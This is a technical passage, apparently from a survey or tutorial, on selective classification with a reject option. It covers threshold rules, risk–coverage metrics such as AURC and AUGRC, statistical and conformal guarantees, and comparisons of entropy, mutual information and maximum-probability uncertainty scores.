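If the loss from a review is a tenth of the loss from a mistake, the system should answer only when its top probability is at least 90%. With two classes, the chance of error never exceeds one half, so a review is never worthwhile if its loss is more than half that of a mistake. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the loss from a review, $c$, can differ from input to input.

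Many users can't say how bad withholding a prediction is compared with making an error. They may instead fix the coverage, for example because a clinic has staff to review 200 cases a day, and ask for the lowest error rate among the predictions that aren't withheld. Or they may fix the error rate at, say, 5% and ask for the highest coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's, a threshold on the chance of error. If a system answers an input with a 30% chance of error and withholds an equally common one with a 10% chance, swapping the two lowers the error rate without changing coverage. Such swaps are ruled out only if the system answers every input below some threshold and withholds every input above it. Inputs exactly at the threshold may have to be answered or withheld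 at random to hit a target exactly.

When the target is an average error rate, the threshold for accepting a single prediction is usually higher. A system that aims for 5% can accept some predictions with a 15% chance of error, because safer ones bring down the average.

A score that ranks inputs in the same order as their chance of error leads to the same decisions as the chance of error itself, but its threshold may differ from $c$. With two classes, a 10% chance of error corresponds to a predictive entropy of 0.325 nats. With more classes, entropy no longer converts to a single error rate, and mutual information never does. Even the top probability gives the right threshold only if it is accurate, so in practice the threshold has to be chosen using labelled examples.

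### A thousand predictions

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and that the 200 most uncertain include 60 of the errors. If the system withholds those 200:

- Coverage is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.
- Selective risk is 40 errors among 800 answers, or 5%, compared with 10% before.
- Of the withheld predictions, 30% were wrong. The other 140 were right, and reviewing them gained nothing.

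Withholding 200 predictions at random would have caught about 20 errors and left the error rate at 10%.

If reviewers correct every mistake they see, 200 reviews prevent 60 errors. The reviews break even when each costs $60/200=0.3$ of the cost of an error. If the reviewers get 10% of the 200 cases wrong, they prevent a net 40 errors and the break-even cost falls to 0.2.

Withholding 200 predictions breaks even, but withholding a different number could give a lower total loss. The table adds plausible results for other thresholds and gives the total loss when each review counts as 0.2 of an error.

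| Withheld | Errors caught | Selective risk | Errors among withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | – | 100 |
| 100 | 45 | 6.1% | 45% | 75 |
| 200 | 60 | 5.0% | 30% | 80 |
| 300 | 70 | 4.3% | 23% | 90 |

Withholding the 100 most uncertain predictions is better than withholding 200, though withholding 200 is still better than withholding none. The second hundred contains only 15 errors, so with a loss of 1 per error and 0.2 per review, reviewing them prevents a loss of 15 but adds a loss of 20. Chow's rule applies to each prediction separately, so the error rate near the threshold matters more than the average error rate among all withheld predictions.

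### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage. To draw one, sort the predictions from most to least certain and compute the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on. The ten predictions used earlier to illustrate AUROC, four of them wrong, give these values:

| Answers given | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
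| Errors among them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 40% |

The risk curve dips from 25% to 20% between four answers and five, because the fifth answer is correct. Such dips are a problem for some statistical guarantees.

The AURC, the area under this curve, is the average of the ten risks, 0.189. Franc and colleagues give it a concrete meaning: it is the expected selective risk for someone who picks the coverage at random. A random ranking would average 0.4, the overall error rate, and a perfect one, with all four errors last, would get 0.113. Since both limits depend on the classifier's accuracy, researchers often rescale the result:

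$$\text{normalised AURC}=\frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}}-\text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}=\frac{0.189-0.113}{0.4-0.113}=0.26$$

A score of 0 means the ranking is the best possible, and 1 means it is no better than random. Paplhám and colleagues also use this form, but they have many human labels per image, so their best ranking orders inputs by true expected loss. Subtracting the best AURC without dividing gives the excess AURC, which is 0.076 here.

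Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. An error at the top of the ranking counts at every coverage, and at low coverage it is averaged over only a few predictions. In a list of 1,000 predictions, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one in the middle. A few mislabelled images can therefore change which method looks better.

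On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the predictive entropy of a Monte Carlo dropout network with a score from Deep Gamblers, a method that trains the network with an extra output for abstaining. The Deep Gamblers network was more accurate and its score ranked errors better by AUROC, yet dropout entropy had the better AURC. Only four of the Deep Gamblers network's 446 errors produced the first peaks in its risk-coverage curve. Both methods made their most confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images.

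Their alternative divides the number of undetected errors by all inputs, including the withheld ones. In the 1,000-prediction example this generalised risk is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%, while selective risk is 5%. The area under its curve, AUGRC, depends only on accuracy $a$ and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

For the ten predictions, with an accuracy of 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.833, this gives $0.04+0.08=0.12$. This value is half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it seems more certain than the correct one. (Traub and colleagues omit the factor of one half in their description.) An error ranked first now counts only twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

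When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. This doesn't show that AURC is always wrong. Someone who plans to answer only the safest tenth of inputs, for example, should care a great deal about confident errors. Both areas are for comparing methods before anyone knows how they will be used. For a system with a known threshold, Traub and colleagues recommend reporting the selective risk at that threshold.

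### How easy errors raise AUROC

Extra errors that are easy to spot raise AUROC, for the same reason that it fell in an earlier example when a network corrected its most uncertain mistakes. Suppose one model makes 100 errors in 1,000 predictions and its uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.80. A second model makes the same errors and another 100, spread at random over inputs the first got right, and gives the new errors its highest uncertainty scores. Every new error outranks every correct prediction, so the second model's AUROC is 0.90.

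The second model is worse. If both models withhold 200 predictions, half of those withheld by the second are mistakes that the first never made. AUGRC accounts for accuracy as well as ranking, so it rises from 0.023 to 0.036, where higher is worse. Jaeger and colleagues argue for judging accuracy and ranking together because changing the uncertainty method often changes the classifier too.

### Setting the threshold on separate data

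The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside some held-out labelled examples as calibration data.
2. Score them exactly as in later use, with the same number of passes per input.
3. Choose the threshold that meets the target.
4. Measure coverage and selective risk on a further set of labelled examples, or compute a bound that allows for the search in step 3.

Fixing the coverage is easier than fixing the error rate because it needs no labels. Setting the threshold at the 80th percentile of the uncertainty scores keeps 80% of the predictions. Fixing the error rate needs labels, and a threshold that just meets the target on the calibration data will often miss it on new data, because its calibration result was partly luck.

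Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to add a safety margin. Suppose a threshold accepts $n$ calibration examples, of which $e$ are wrong. The upper bound on the true error rate is the value $b$ at which so few errors would be an unlikely stroke of luck:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing at most $e$ errors if the true rate is $b$. For 40 errors in 800 answers and $\delta=0.05$, the solution is $b=6.5\%$. A bound computed this way falls below the true error rate for at most 5% of possible calibration sets. Ten times as much data with the same observed rate, 400 errors in 8,000, would lower the bound to 5.4%. For the bound to be at most 5% with 800 answers, there can be no more than 29 errors.

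These figures are for one threshold chosen in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes it more likely that the chosen one looks good by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv use binary search, which tries only about $\log_2 m$ thresholds for $m$ calibration examples, and divide $\delta$ by the number tried. For 1,000 examples, that means ten thresholds at $\delta=0.005$ each, which raises the bound for 40 errors in 800 from 6.5% to 7.3%.

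The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 93.5% accurate. About 5,000 images were used to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. The score was the network's top probability, and $\delta$ was 0.001. The table gives results for four of the six targets.

| Target error rate | Bound | Error rate on new images | Coverage on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
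| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.98% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The error rate on new images stayed below the bound for all six targets. The bound is valid for any score, even a useless one, because it counts only errors among accepted predictions. With a poor score, the search either misses the target or reaches it only by rejecting many more predictions.

### Conformal risk control

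A different kind of guarantee comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It limits the expected loss on the next input to a chosen level $\alpha$. Let $\lambda$ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it grows, and let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the average loss on $n$ calibration examples. If no loss can exceed 1, the method picks the least cautious setting for which

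$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The extra term treats the next input as having the worst possible loss. The method requires that more caution never increases the loss on any example. Generalised risk satisfies this, since withholding an answer can only remove an undetected error. With 1,000 calibration examples and $\alpha=5\%$, one can lower the threshold until at most 49 undetected errors remain, because $(49+1)/1001$ is just under 0.05. On average, at most 5% of all future inputs will then get a wrong answer that nobody reviews. At 80% coverage, that limit is 6.25% of the answers given.

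The average here is over both future inputs and possible calibration sets, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. The binomial bound holds with high probability for the particular threshold in use. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a network missed in gut images. Over 1,000 random data splits, the measured share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If those results follow a bell curve, the network missed more than 10% in about 45% of the splits, but the guarantee still held because it applies to the average. A hospital that will calibrate once and use the result for years may prefer the binomial bound.

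Selective risk doesn't meet the requirement, because withholding a correct answer raises the error rate among the rest. The original paper proves that the method can then fail by almost any amount. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, offers a guarantee that depends on how stable the threshold is. Let $K$ be the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one example drops out of the data. If the method picks the lowest confidence threshold that meets a target error rate $\alpha$, and coverage is $\phi$, then

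$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{answered})\le\alpha+\frac{1}{\phi}\cdot\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

The published formula omits the division by $\phi$, which follows from the definition of the loss. With 1,000 calibration examples, a 5% target, 80% coverage and an average $K$ of 5, the limit is 6.2%. Users can estimate the average $K$ by resampling their calibration data. This average is small when the score ranks errors well, because the running error rate then crosses the target once and moves away. If the error rate stays close to the target over much of the ranking, a single example can shift the threshold a lot and the guarantee becomes weak.

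Other recent work tries to guarantee more than the error rate. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sets targets for coverage and risk together and lets the classifier return a small set of possible classes. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) jointly bounds the error rate among answers, how often the system answers, and the net benefit of withholding answers. A radiology department planning its staffing needs to know how often the system will answer as much as it needs to know the error rate.

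These guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the calibration data. The binomial bound requires independent draws from the same source, and conformal methods require that calibration and future examples could be swapped without changing the statistics. Scans from the same patient are not independent, so 40 errors in 800 scans from 80 patients give less certainty than the 6.5% bound suggests. A new scanner or a different hospital can violate the assumptions of both methods, and the thresholds may then fail without warning.

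### When some errors cost more

Counting errors gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm. Suppose that 20 of the 100 errors in the running example are missed cancers, each causing 10 units of harm, and the other 80 are false alarms, each causing 1. The total harm is 280 units. If the 60 errors caught include only 5 missed cancers, 175 units remain. Withholding has then removed 60% of the errors but less than 40% of the harm, without accounting for the burden of reviewing the withheld predictions.

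The remedy is to replace the chance of error with the expected cost of the answer. If $\ell(k,\hat y)$ is the cost of answering $\hat y$ when the true class is $k$, that expected cost is

$$r(x)=\sum_k\mu_k\,\ell(k,\hat y)$$

The proof by Franc and colleagues allows any such losses, so the best rule is still to withhold the answer when $r(x)$ is too high. The best answer may change, however. With the losses above and a 20% chance of cancer, answering "cancer" has an expected loss of 0.8, compared with 2 for "healthy", even though "healthy" is four times as probable.

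Suppose also that a review costs 0.5, and let $p$ be the probability of cancer. Answering "healthy" has an expected cost of $10p$, which is below 0.5 when $p$ is under 5%. Answering "cancer" has an expected cost of $1-p$, which is below 0.5 when $p$ is over 50%. A person should review the cases in between. This gives two thresholds on $p$, as in the two-class models that *MOBA* (2019) describes.

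No single threshold on entropy can reproduce this, since entropy is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. At $p=0.08$ the entropy is 0.28 nats, and at $p=0.6$ it is 0.67. A threshold of 0.4 nats would therefore accept "healthy" for the first patient and discard "cancer" for the second, even though the expected loss is 0.8 for the first answer and only 0.4 for the second. Mutual information doesn't distinguish between the classes either, unless one splits it by class, as Toure and Stephens do for eye disease.

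Even when all errors are equally serious, a separate threshold for each class can do better than Chow's single threshold if the estimated probabilities contain errors, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports for satellite and aerial images. A class with inflated probabilities, for example, may need a stricter threshold. Rare classes also make the overall error rate a misleading target, as Pugnana and Ruggieri warn for healthcare and finance. If 2% of patients are ill, a classifier that labels everyone healthy has an error rate of 2% at full coverage but misses every ill patient.

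### When withholding helps some groups less

An overall guarantee can also hide large differences between groups of people, for example when the 1,000 predictions concern two groups and the network is overconfident about the smaller one.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Error rate before | 7.5% | 20% | 10% |
| Withheld | 180 | 20 | 200 |
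| Errors caught | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Error rate after | 0.8% | 19.4% | 5% |

The system meets its 5% target, but nearly all the benefit goes to group A. Withholding predictions has increased the ratio between the groups' error rates from under 3 to 24. It can also raise a group's error rate if the network is more certain when it is wrong about that group than when it is right. On its whole test set, the cough classifier in *SECURE-AI* was more certain when it was wrong.

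Reporting coverage and selective risk for each group would reveal the difference, and setting a separate threshold for each group could reduce it. Both need enough labelled examples. For a group with 9 errors in 180 answers, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is 8.6%. Researchers are still working on guarantees that hold for each group, for instance in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026).

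Withholding a prediction can also cause harm, for example when a person waits longer than others for a loan decision because their application always goes to manual review. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that a dishonest operator could exploit this by making a model artificially uncertain about chosen people, denying them service while the model's accuracy remains high. As a defence, Rabanser proposes combining calibration checks with cryptographic proof that the operator ran the model it claims to have run.

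### What limits selective classifiers now

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that answers every input it would get right before any it would get wrong. With an accuracy of 90%, the ideal system makes no mistakes up to 90% coverage. The classifier in the running example is 95% accurate at 80% coverage, so it falls short by 5 percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot bound this gap by a sum of five parts:

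- ambiguity in the inputs, which no score can remove
- a network too weak to learn the best classification rule
- a score that ranks the predictions in the wrong order
- chance variation from having limited data
- imperfect training and changes in the data after training.

In the experiments, larger networks came closer to the ideal on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, while images that people label inconsistently moved the results further from it. A stronger network often also ranks its errors better, so the parts overlap and their sum doesn't give the exact contribution of each.

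Their most practical result is that better calibration hardly narrows the gap, because it changes the ranking little or not at all. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, can change the ranking slightly when there are more than two classes. On CIFAR-100 it made the probabilities much more accurate but left the gap almost as large. Histogram binning, which replaces nearby scores with one shared value, can make the ranking worse because it creates ties that the system must break at random. Deep ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging several networks changes the ranking.

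Rabanser and Papernot also describe testing whether a score could be improved by training a second model to predict which of the classifier's answers are wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the score does, the input contains useful information that the ranking doesn't reflect. In the two-group example, a second model given each person's group could move the risky answers about group B up the list.

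The gap as they define it counts all errors equally, and they leave cases where some errors matter more than others to future work. Rabanser found that many uncertainty scores get worse when training includes random noise to protect the privacy of people in the data, as medical applications may require.

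## Entropy, mutual information and maximum probability compared

A better score catches the same number of errors while withholding fewer correct answers. In most direct comparisons, maximum probability detects misclassifications at least as well as predictive entropy, and mutual information does worst. The differences range from negligible to large, depending on the network and the data.

### Dropout networks on six image datasets

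Jaeger and colleagues ran the broadest early comparison. They trained convolutional networks on six datasets and made 50 dropout passes per image. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, BREEDS, iWildCam (animal photographs from camera traps) and CAMELYON (microscope images of tissue that may contain cancer). The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 on ordinary test images, so 67.0 means an error rate of 6.7% averaged over all levels of coverage.

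| Data | Maximum probability | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 52.6 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 53.5 |
| BREEDS | 7.79 | 7.89 | 7.94 | 8.19 |
| CAMELYON | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.94 | 7.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.0 | 72.4 | 72.5 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.23 | 5.43 | 5.49 | 5.71 |
| SVHN | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.85 | 4.91 |

No score beats the maximum probability on any of the six. On CIFAR-100, the AURC is 8% higher with predictive entropy than with maximum probability, and 15% higher with mutual information. Most figures are averages of five training runs, but those for BREEDS come from only two, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance.

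CAMELYON has only two classes, tumour and normal tissue, so maximum probability and predictive entropy must rank its images identically, and their results match. Entropy falls furthest behind maximum probability on CIFAR-100, perhaps because it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the 99 other classes. That can't be the whole explanation, since iWildCam has even more classes and the gap there is under 2%.

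With a vision transformer, the choice of score hardly mattered. The three main scores had AURCs of 13.7, 13.8 and 13.9 on CIFAR-100, and 0.86, 0.86 and 0.87 on CIFAR-10. Averaging over dropout passes can matter more than the choice of score. On iWildCam, the convolutional network's maximum probability had an AURC of 62.3 without dropout passes and 52.6 with them.

Jaeger and colleagues also tested the networks on changed data. In the first six rows of the next table, the images still belong to known classes, so these rows test how well the scores detect ordinary misclassifications. The last six rows include images from classes the network never learned, which it always misclassifies. Jaeger and colleagues removed the network's mistakes on known classes from these rows, which therefore test only how well the scores separate images of new classes from correctly classified images. Tiny ImageNet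 is a set of small everyday photographs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Maximum probability | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, classes in groups | Unseen members of each group | 217 | 217 | 221 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted images | 269 | 273 | 282 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images | 81.4 | 81.3 | 88.2 |
| CAMELYON | Other hospitals | 151 | 151 | 164 |
| iWildCam | Other camera locations | 65.9 | 67.1 | 71.0 |
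| BREEDS | Unseen subtypes | 173 | 173 | 176 |
| iWildCam | New animals | 180 | 175 | 218 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 311 | 312 | 313 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 546 | 540 | 535 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 318 | 306 | 302 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 226 | 224 | 227 |
| SVHN | Unseen digits | 164 | 163 | 165 |

If mutual information measured lack of knowledge well, it should beat the other scores on new classes. It does when the CIFAR-100 network is shown house numbers or Tiny ImageNet, but its AURC is only about 1% lower than that of predictive entropy. On new animals in iWildCam, its AURC is 25% higher than that of predictive entropy. When the CIFAR-10 network is shown house numbers, even expected entropy, which is supposed to measure ambiguity, has a lower AURC than mutual information (429 against 453). Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the scores' performance doesn't reveal two distinct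 kinds of uncertainty.

### Deep ensembles and the choice of predicting model

In deep ensembles, mutual information comes closer to matching the performance of predictive entropy. Schweighofer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, and repeated the experiment five times. They ranked the test predictions by each score and measured accuracy on the most certain ones, varying the share kept from half to all. The table gives the area under this accuracy curve, averaged over the four datasets, where higher is better. It doesn't include maximum probability because they compared only measures based on entropy.

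| Model that predicts | Random ranking | One network's own entropy | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Best measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 83.02 | 89.20 | 90.23 | 90.07 | 90.30 |
| One fixed network | 79.67 | 87.50 | 88.12 | 88.12 | 88.24 |
| A random member each time | 80.53 | 87.61 | 88.79 | 88.75 | 88.90 |

For the averaged predictions, predictive entropy improves on a random ranking by 7.21 points and mutual information by 7.05. The 0.16-point difference is about three times the standard deviation between runs, so it is probably real, but few users would notice it.

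The best measure for averaged predictions adds a second term to predictive entropy:

$$H(\mu)+\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu\,\|\,p^{(s)}\big)$$

The second term is the average distance from the mean prediction to each member's prediction. This measure is only 0.07 points better than plain entropy, and it can be infinite.

When a single network makes the prediction, the other nine can still help to check it. The best measure then replaces $\mu$ in the formula with that network's own prediction. Suppose nine networks give an image a 90% chance of showing a bear and the tenth gives a 99% chance of an ape. Mutual information is the same whichever network makes the prediction, but the average distance from that network to all ten is 2.00 nats if it is the tenth and 0.38 nats if it is one of the other nine. This measure therefore correctly rates the tenth network's prediction as more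 doubtful.

Schweighofer and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the uncertainty measure to suit the model that makes the predictions. This advice is worth following when a single network makes the predictions but an ensemble is also available, because the single network's own entropy does 0.74 points worse than the best measure. For averaged predictions, predictive entropy is nearly as good as any other measure they tried.

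### A pretrained transformer and a classifier of emotions

Two comparisons from 2026 found larger gaps. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, build an ensemble from one large pretrained network. They split each weight matrix into directions and the strength of each direction. All members share the directions, but each learns its own strengths, which adds about 1% or less to the number of weights.

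Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, sorted Reddit comments into 28 emotions. Their sampling method trains in cycles that start with large steps, which move the weights to a new region, and end with small, noisy steps, when it collects posterior samples. They compared 30 samples from this method with 20 dropout passes and a five-member ensemble.

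| Study and samples | Task | Measure | Maximum probability | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkoglu and colleagues, deep ensemble | Errors on CIFAR-100 | AURC × 1000 | 28 | – | 34 |
| Same study, cheap ensemble | Errors on CIFAR-100 | AURC × 1000 | 28 | – | 35 |
| Same study, deep ensemble | CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar data | AUROC | – | 81.9% | 82.5% |
| Same study, cheap ensemble | CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar data | AUROC | – | 83.9% | 82.7% |
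| Inoshita and Ueno, cyclical sampling | Errors on emotions | AUROC | – | 69.8% | 63.9% |
| Same study, dropout | Errors on emotions | AUROC | – | 67.9% | 53.7% |
| Same study, ensemble | Errors on emotions | AUROC | – | 67.9% | 52.6% |

On CIFAR-100, using the maximum probability to flag uncertain predictions leaves fewer undetected errors than using mutual information. If the deep ensemble withholds the 30% of predictions it scores as most uncertain, 97.1% of the remaining predictions are correct with the maximum probability and 95.4% with mutual information. On the 10,000 test images, that leaves about 200 undetected errors with the maximum probability and 320 with mutual information.

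Turkoglu and colleagues conclude that mutual information is the more informative score for unfamiliar inputs. Their results only partly support this, since mutual information does better than entropy in the deep ensemble but worse in the lightweight one. These comparisons also come from a single training run.

Members of the low-compute ensemble disagree very little. Its mutual information on familiar images averages 0.007 nats, compared with 0.110 for the deep ensemble, yet ranks errors almost as well as the deep ensemble's does. A mutual information threshold chosen for one ensemble would therefore be useless for the other.

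The emotion classifier is a hard case for mutual information. Three to five people labelled each comment, and an answer counts as wrong if it differs from the majority's. Many errors therefore probably come from ambiguity, which mutual information doesn't detect. Inoshita and Ueno also sampled only the last layer, which has 21,532 of the network's roughly 125 million weights, so the samples can't reflect uncertainty about the rest. Even the entropy of one ordinary network had a higher AUROC (68.3%) than all three versions of mutual information.

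### How strongly the two parts of entropy correlate

Predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information. These two parts tend to rise and fall together, so predictive entropy and mutual information often flag the same inputs. If the two parts ranked all inputs in the same order, their sum would too, and all three scores would catch the same errors.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that this is nearly the case. They computed both parts for twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including dropout and deep ensembles. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

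Mucsányi and colleagues also tested how well these and several simpler methods find errors on ImageNet. Most had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary single network's. For each sampling method, they tried fourteen ways of turning the samples into a score and kept the best, so a poor choice of score doesn't explain the small gains. The methods' rankings differed substantially between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on nine of the thirteen tasks, which is a reason not to generalise from results on small images.

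They consider the high correlations a failure to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data, so networks also know less about them. They estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. As further evidence, they paired an ordinary network's score with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.15, although the first tracked ambiguity and the second detected corrupted images well. However, they had tuned the second score on corruption of the same severity as in the test, and it no longer performed better than the alternatives at the next severity level.

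de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, which they revised in 2026, reply that correlation is the wrong test. They argue that if the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties correlate in a dataset, valid estimates of them must correlate too. On data where ambiguous images are also the least familiar, two uncorrelated estimates could not both be right.

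The reply is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't account for the size of the correlations. Perfect estimates would correlate exactly as strongly as the true quantities do. If the true correlation is 0.45, an observed correlation of 0.9 still means that the estimates mix the two kinds of uncertainty. But 0.45 may be too low. Mucsányi and colleagues measured ambiguity by how much human labellers disagreed about each image, which is a rough measure with many ties. Almost all the methods they tested had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with this measure, so it may understate every correlation with ambiguity.

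De Jong and colleagues propose changing one kind of uncertainty at a time:

- They retrained networks on between 1% and 100% of the training data. Less data should raise epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged.
- They randomly shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels. More shuffling should raise aleatoric uncertainty and, except in extreme cases, leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged.

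On CIFAR-10, mutual information measured epistemic uncertainty fairly well. It fell as the training set grew and changed relatively little as the labels became noisier. Expected entropy was a worse measure of aleatoric uncertainty, because it rose with more training data although the images were no more ambiguous. A deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet gave a similar result. Its epistemic estimate was sound, but its aleatoric estimate was contaminated by epistemic uncertainty.

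The finding on training set size seems to conflict with Wimmer and colleagues' experiments, where mutual information often stayed low when data were scarce. This may be because de Jong and colleagues trained longer on small datasets to fit them properly. Starting from a pretrained network may also weaken the separation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Toure and Stephens found that the epistemic estimate correlated with aleatoric uncertainty at 0.985 in a pretrained network and 0.312 in one trained from scratch.

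The correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty can also fall without the model separating them any better. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation was 0.91 for a network trained by variational inference, and it fell when the researchers removed the cases with the highest total uncertainty. They took this as a sign that the models had learned to tell the two kinds apart. But total uncertainty is high mainly when both kinds are high, so removing those cases tends to lower the correlation whatever the models have learned.

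A network can also separate the two parts well and still underestimate its own ignorance. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, derive what an epistemic score ought to measure. Let $\mu^*$ be the average prediction under the correct posterior and $\hat p$ the prediction the system actually makes. Under log loss, the expected avoidable loss is

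$$\text{mutual information under the correct posterior}+\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu^*\,\|\,\hat p\big)$$

The second term is the loss from predicting something other than the correct average, for instance because the network is too simple for the data. Disagreement between the network's own samples need not reflect this loss. Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on artificial regression problems where the correct posterior was known, but did not test classifiers. Most methods' epistemic estimates followed the spread of the correct posterior more closely than they followed the full avoidable loss.

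A strong correlation between two scores matters most when someone must decide what to do with a flagged image, because scores that always rise together can't help them choose between responses. De Jong and colleagues give the example of asking a person about an unfamiliar object but taking a new picture if the object isn't visible.

### Where mutual information does better

Schweighofer and colleagues found that epistemic measures were best at distinguishing moderately corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. At the highest level of corruption, the other measures did equally well. The advantage disappeared when the unfamiliar data came from a different dataset, where an epistemic measure ranked first in only one of 16 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. These experiments tested outlier detection, but mutual information has also outperformed entropy at finding errors in some tests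 on eye disease, which the next section describes.

Mutual information can detect errors better than predictive entropy only if subtracting expected entropy removes more noise than useful information. This is most plausible when few inputs are truly ambiguous and expected entropy varies for reasons mostly unrelated to errors. The small gaps in Schweighofer and colleagues' ensembles show that the subtraction sometimes barely affects error detection, but the emotion classifier shows that it can also remove most of the information useful for ranking inputs.

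Mutual information isn't reliably better than predictive entropy even in active learning, the task for which Houlsby and colleagues adopted it. Schweighofer and colleagues found that choosing training examples by mutual information worked about as well as choosing them by predictive entropy on MNIST and worse on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Inoshita and Ueno's classifier reached about 46% accuracy when trained on comments chosen by entropy or at random. With mutual information, three runs ended at 30%, 8% and 20%, because comments with rare emotions kept being selected.

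### Trained error detectors

One can train a second model to recognise the first one's mistakes instead of using a fixed formula. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2020) presents one such method, RED, which corrects the largest class probability.

1. Give each training example a target of 1 if the classifier gets it right and 0 if it gets it wrong.
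2. Subtract the classifier's largest class probability from the target. The result is the residual.
3. Fit a Gaussian process, which predicts by comparing a new case with known ones, to the residuals. Two cases count as similar if both their inputs and their class probabilities are alike.
4. For a new input, add the predicted residual to the largest class probability. A low total suggests an error.

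The predicted residual is

$$\bar r=\mathbf{k}^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{r}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ lists the known residuals, $\mathbf{k}$ contains the new case's similarity to each known case, $K$ contains their similarities to one another, and $\sigma^2$ allows for noise.

In the earlier two-scanner example, the top probability was too high for the first scanner's images (0.95, with 70% accuracy) and correct for the second's (0.85). If the Gaussian process can tell the scanners apart, it should predict residuals of about −0.25 and 0. The corrected scores are then 0.70 and 0.85, so the first scanner's images correctly appear riskier. Entropy and the maximum probability can't provide this correction, because they are computed only from the network's predicted probabilities.

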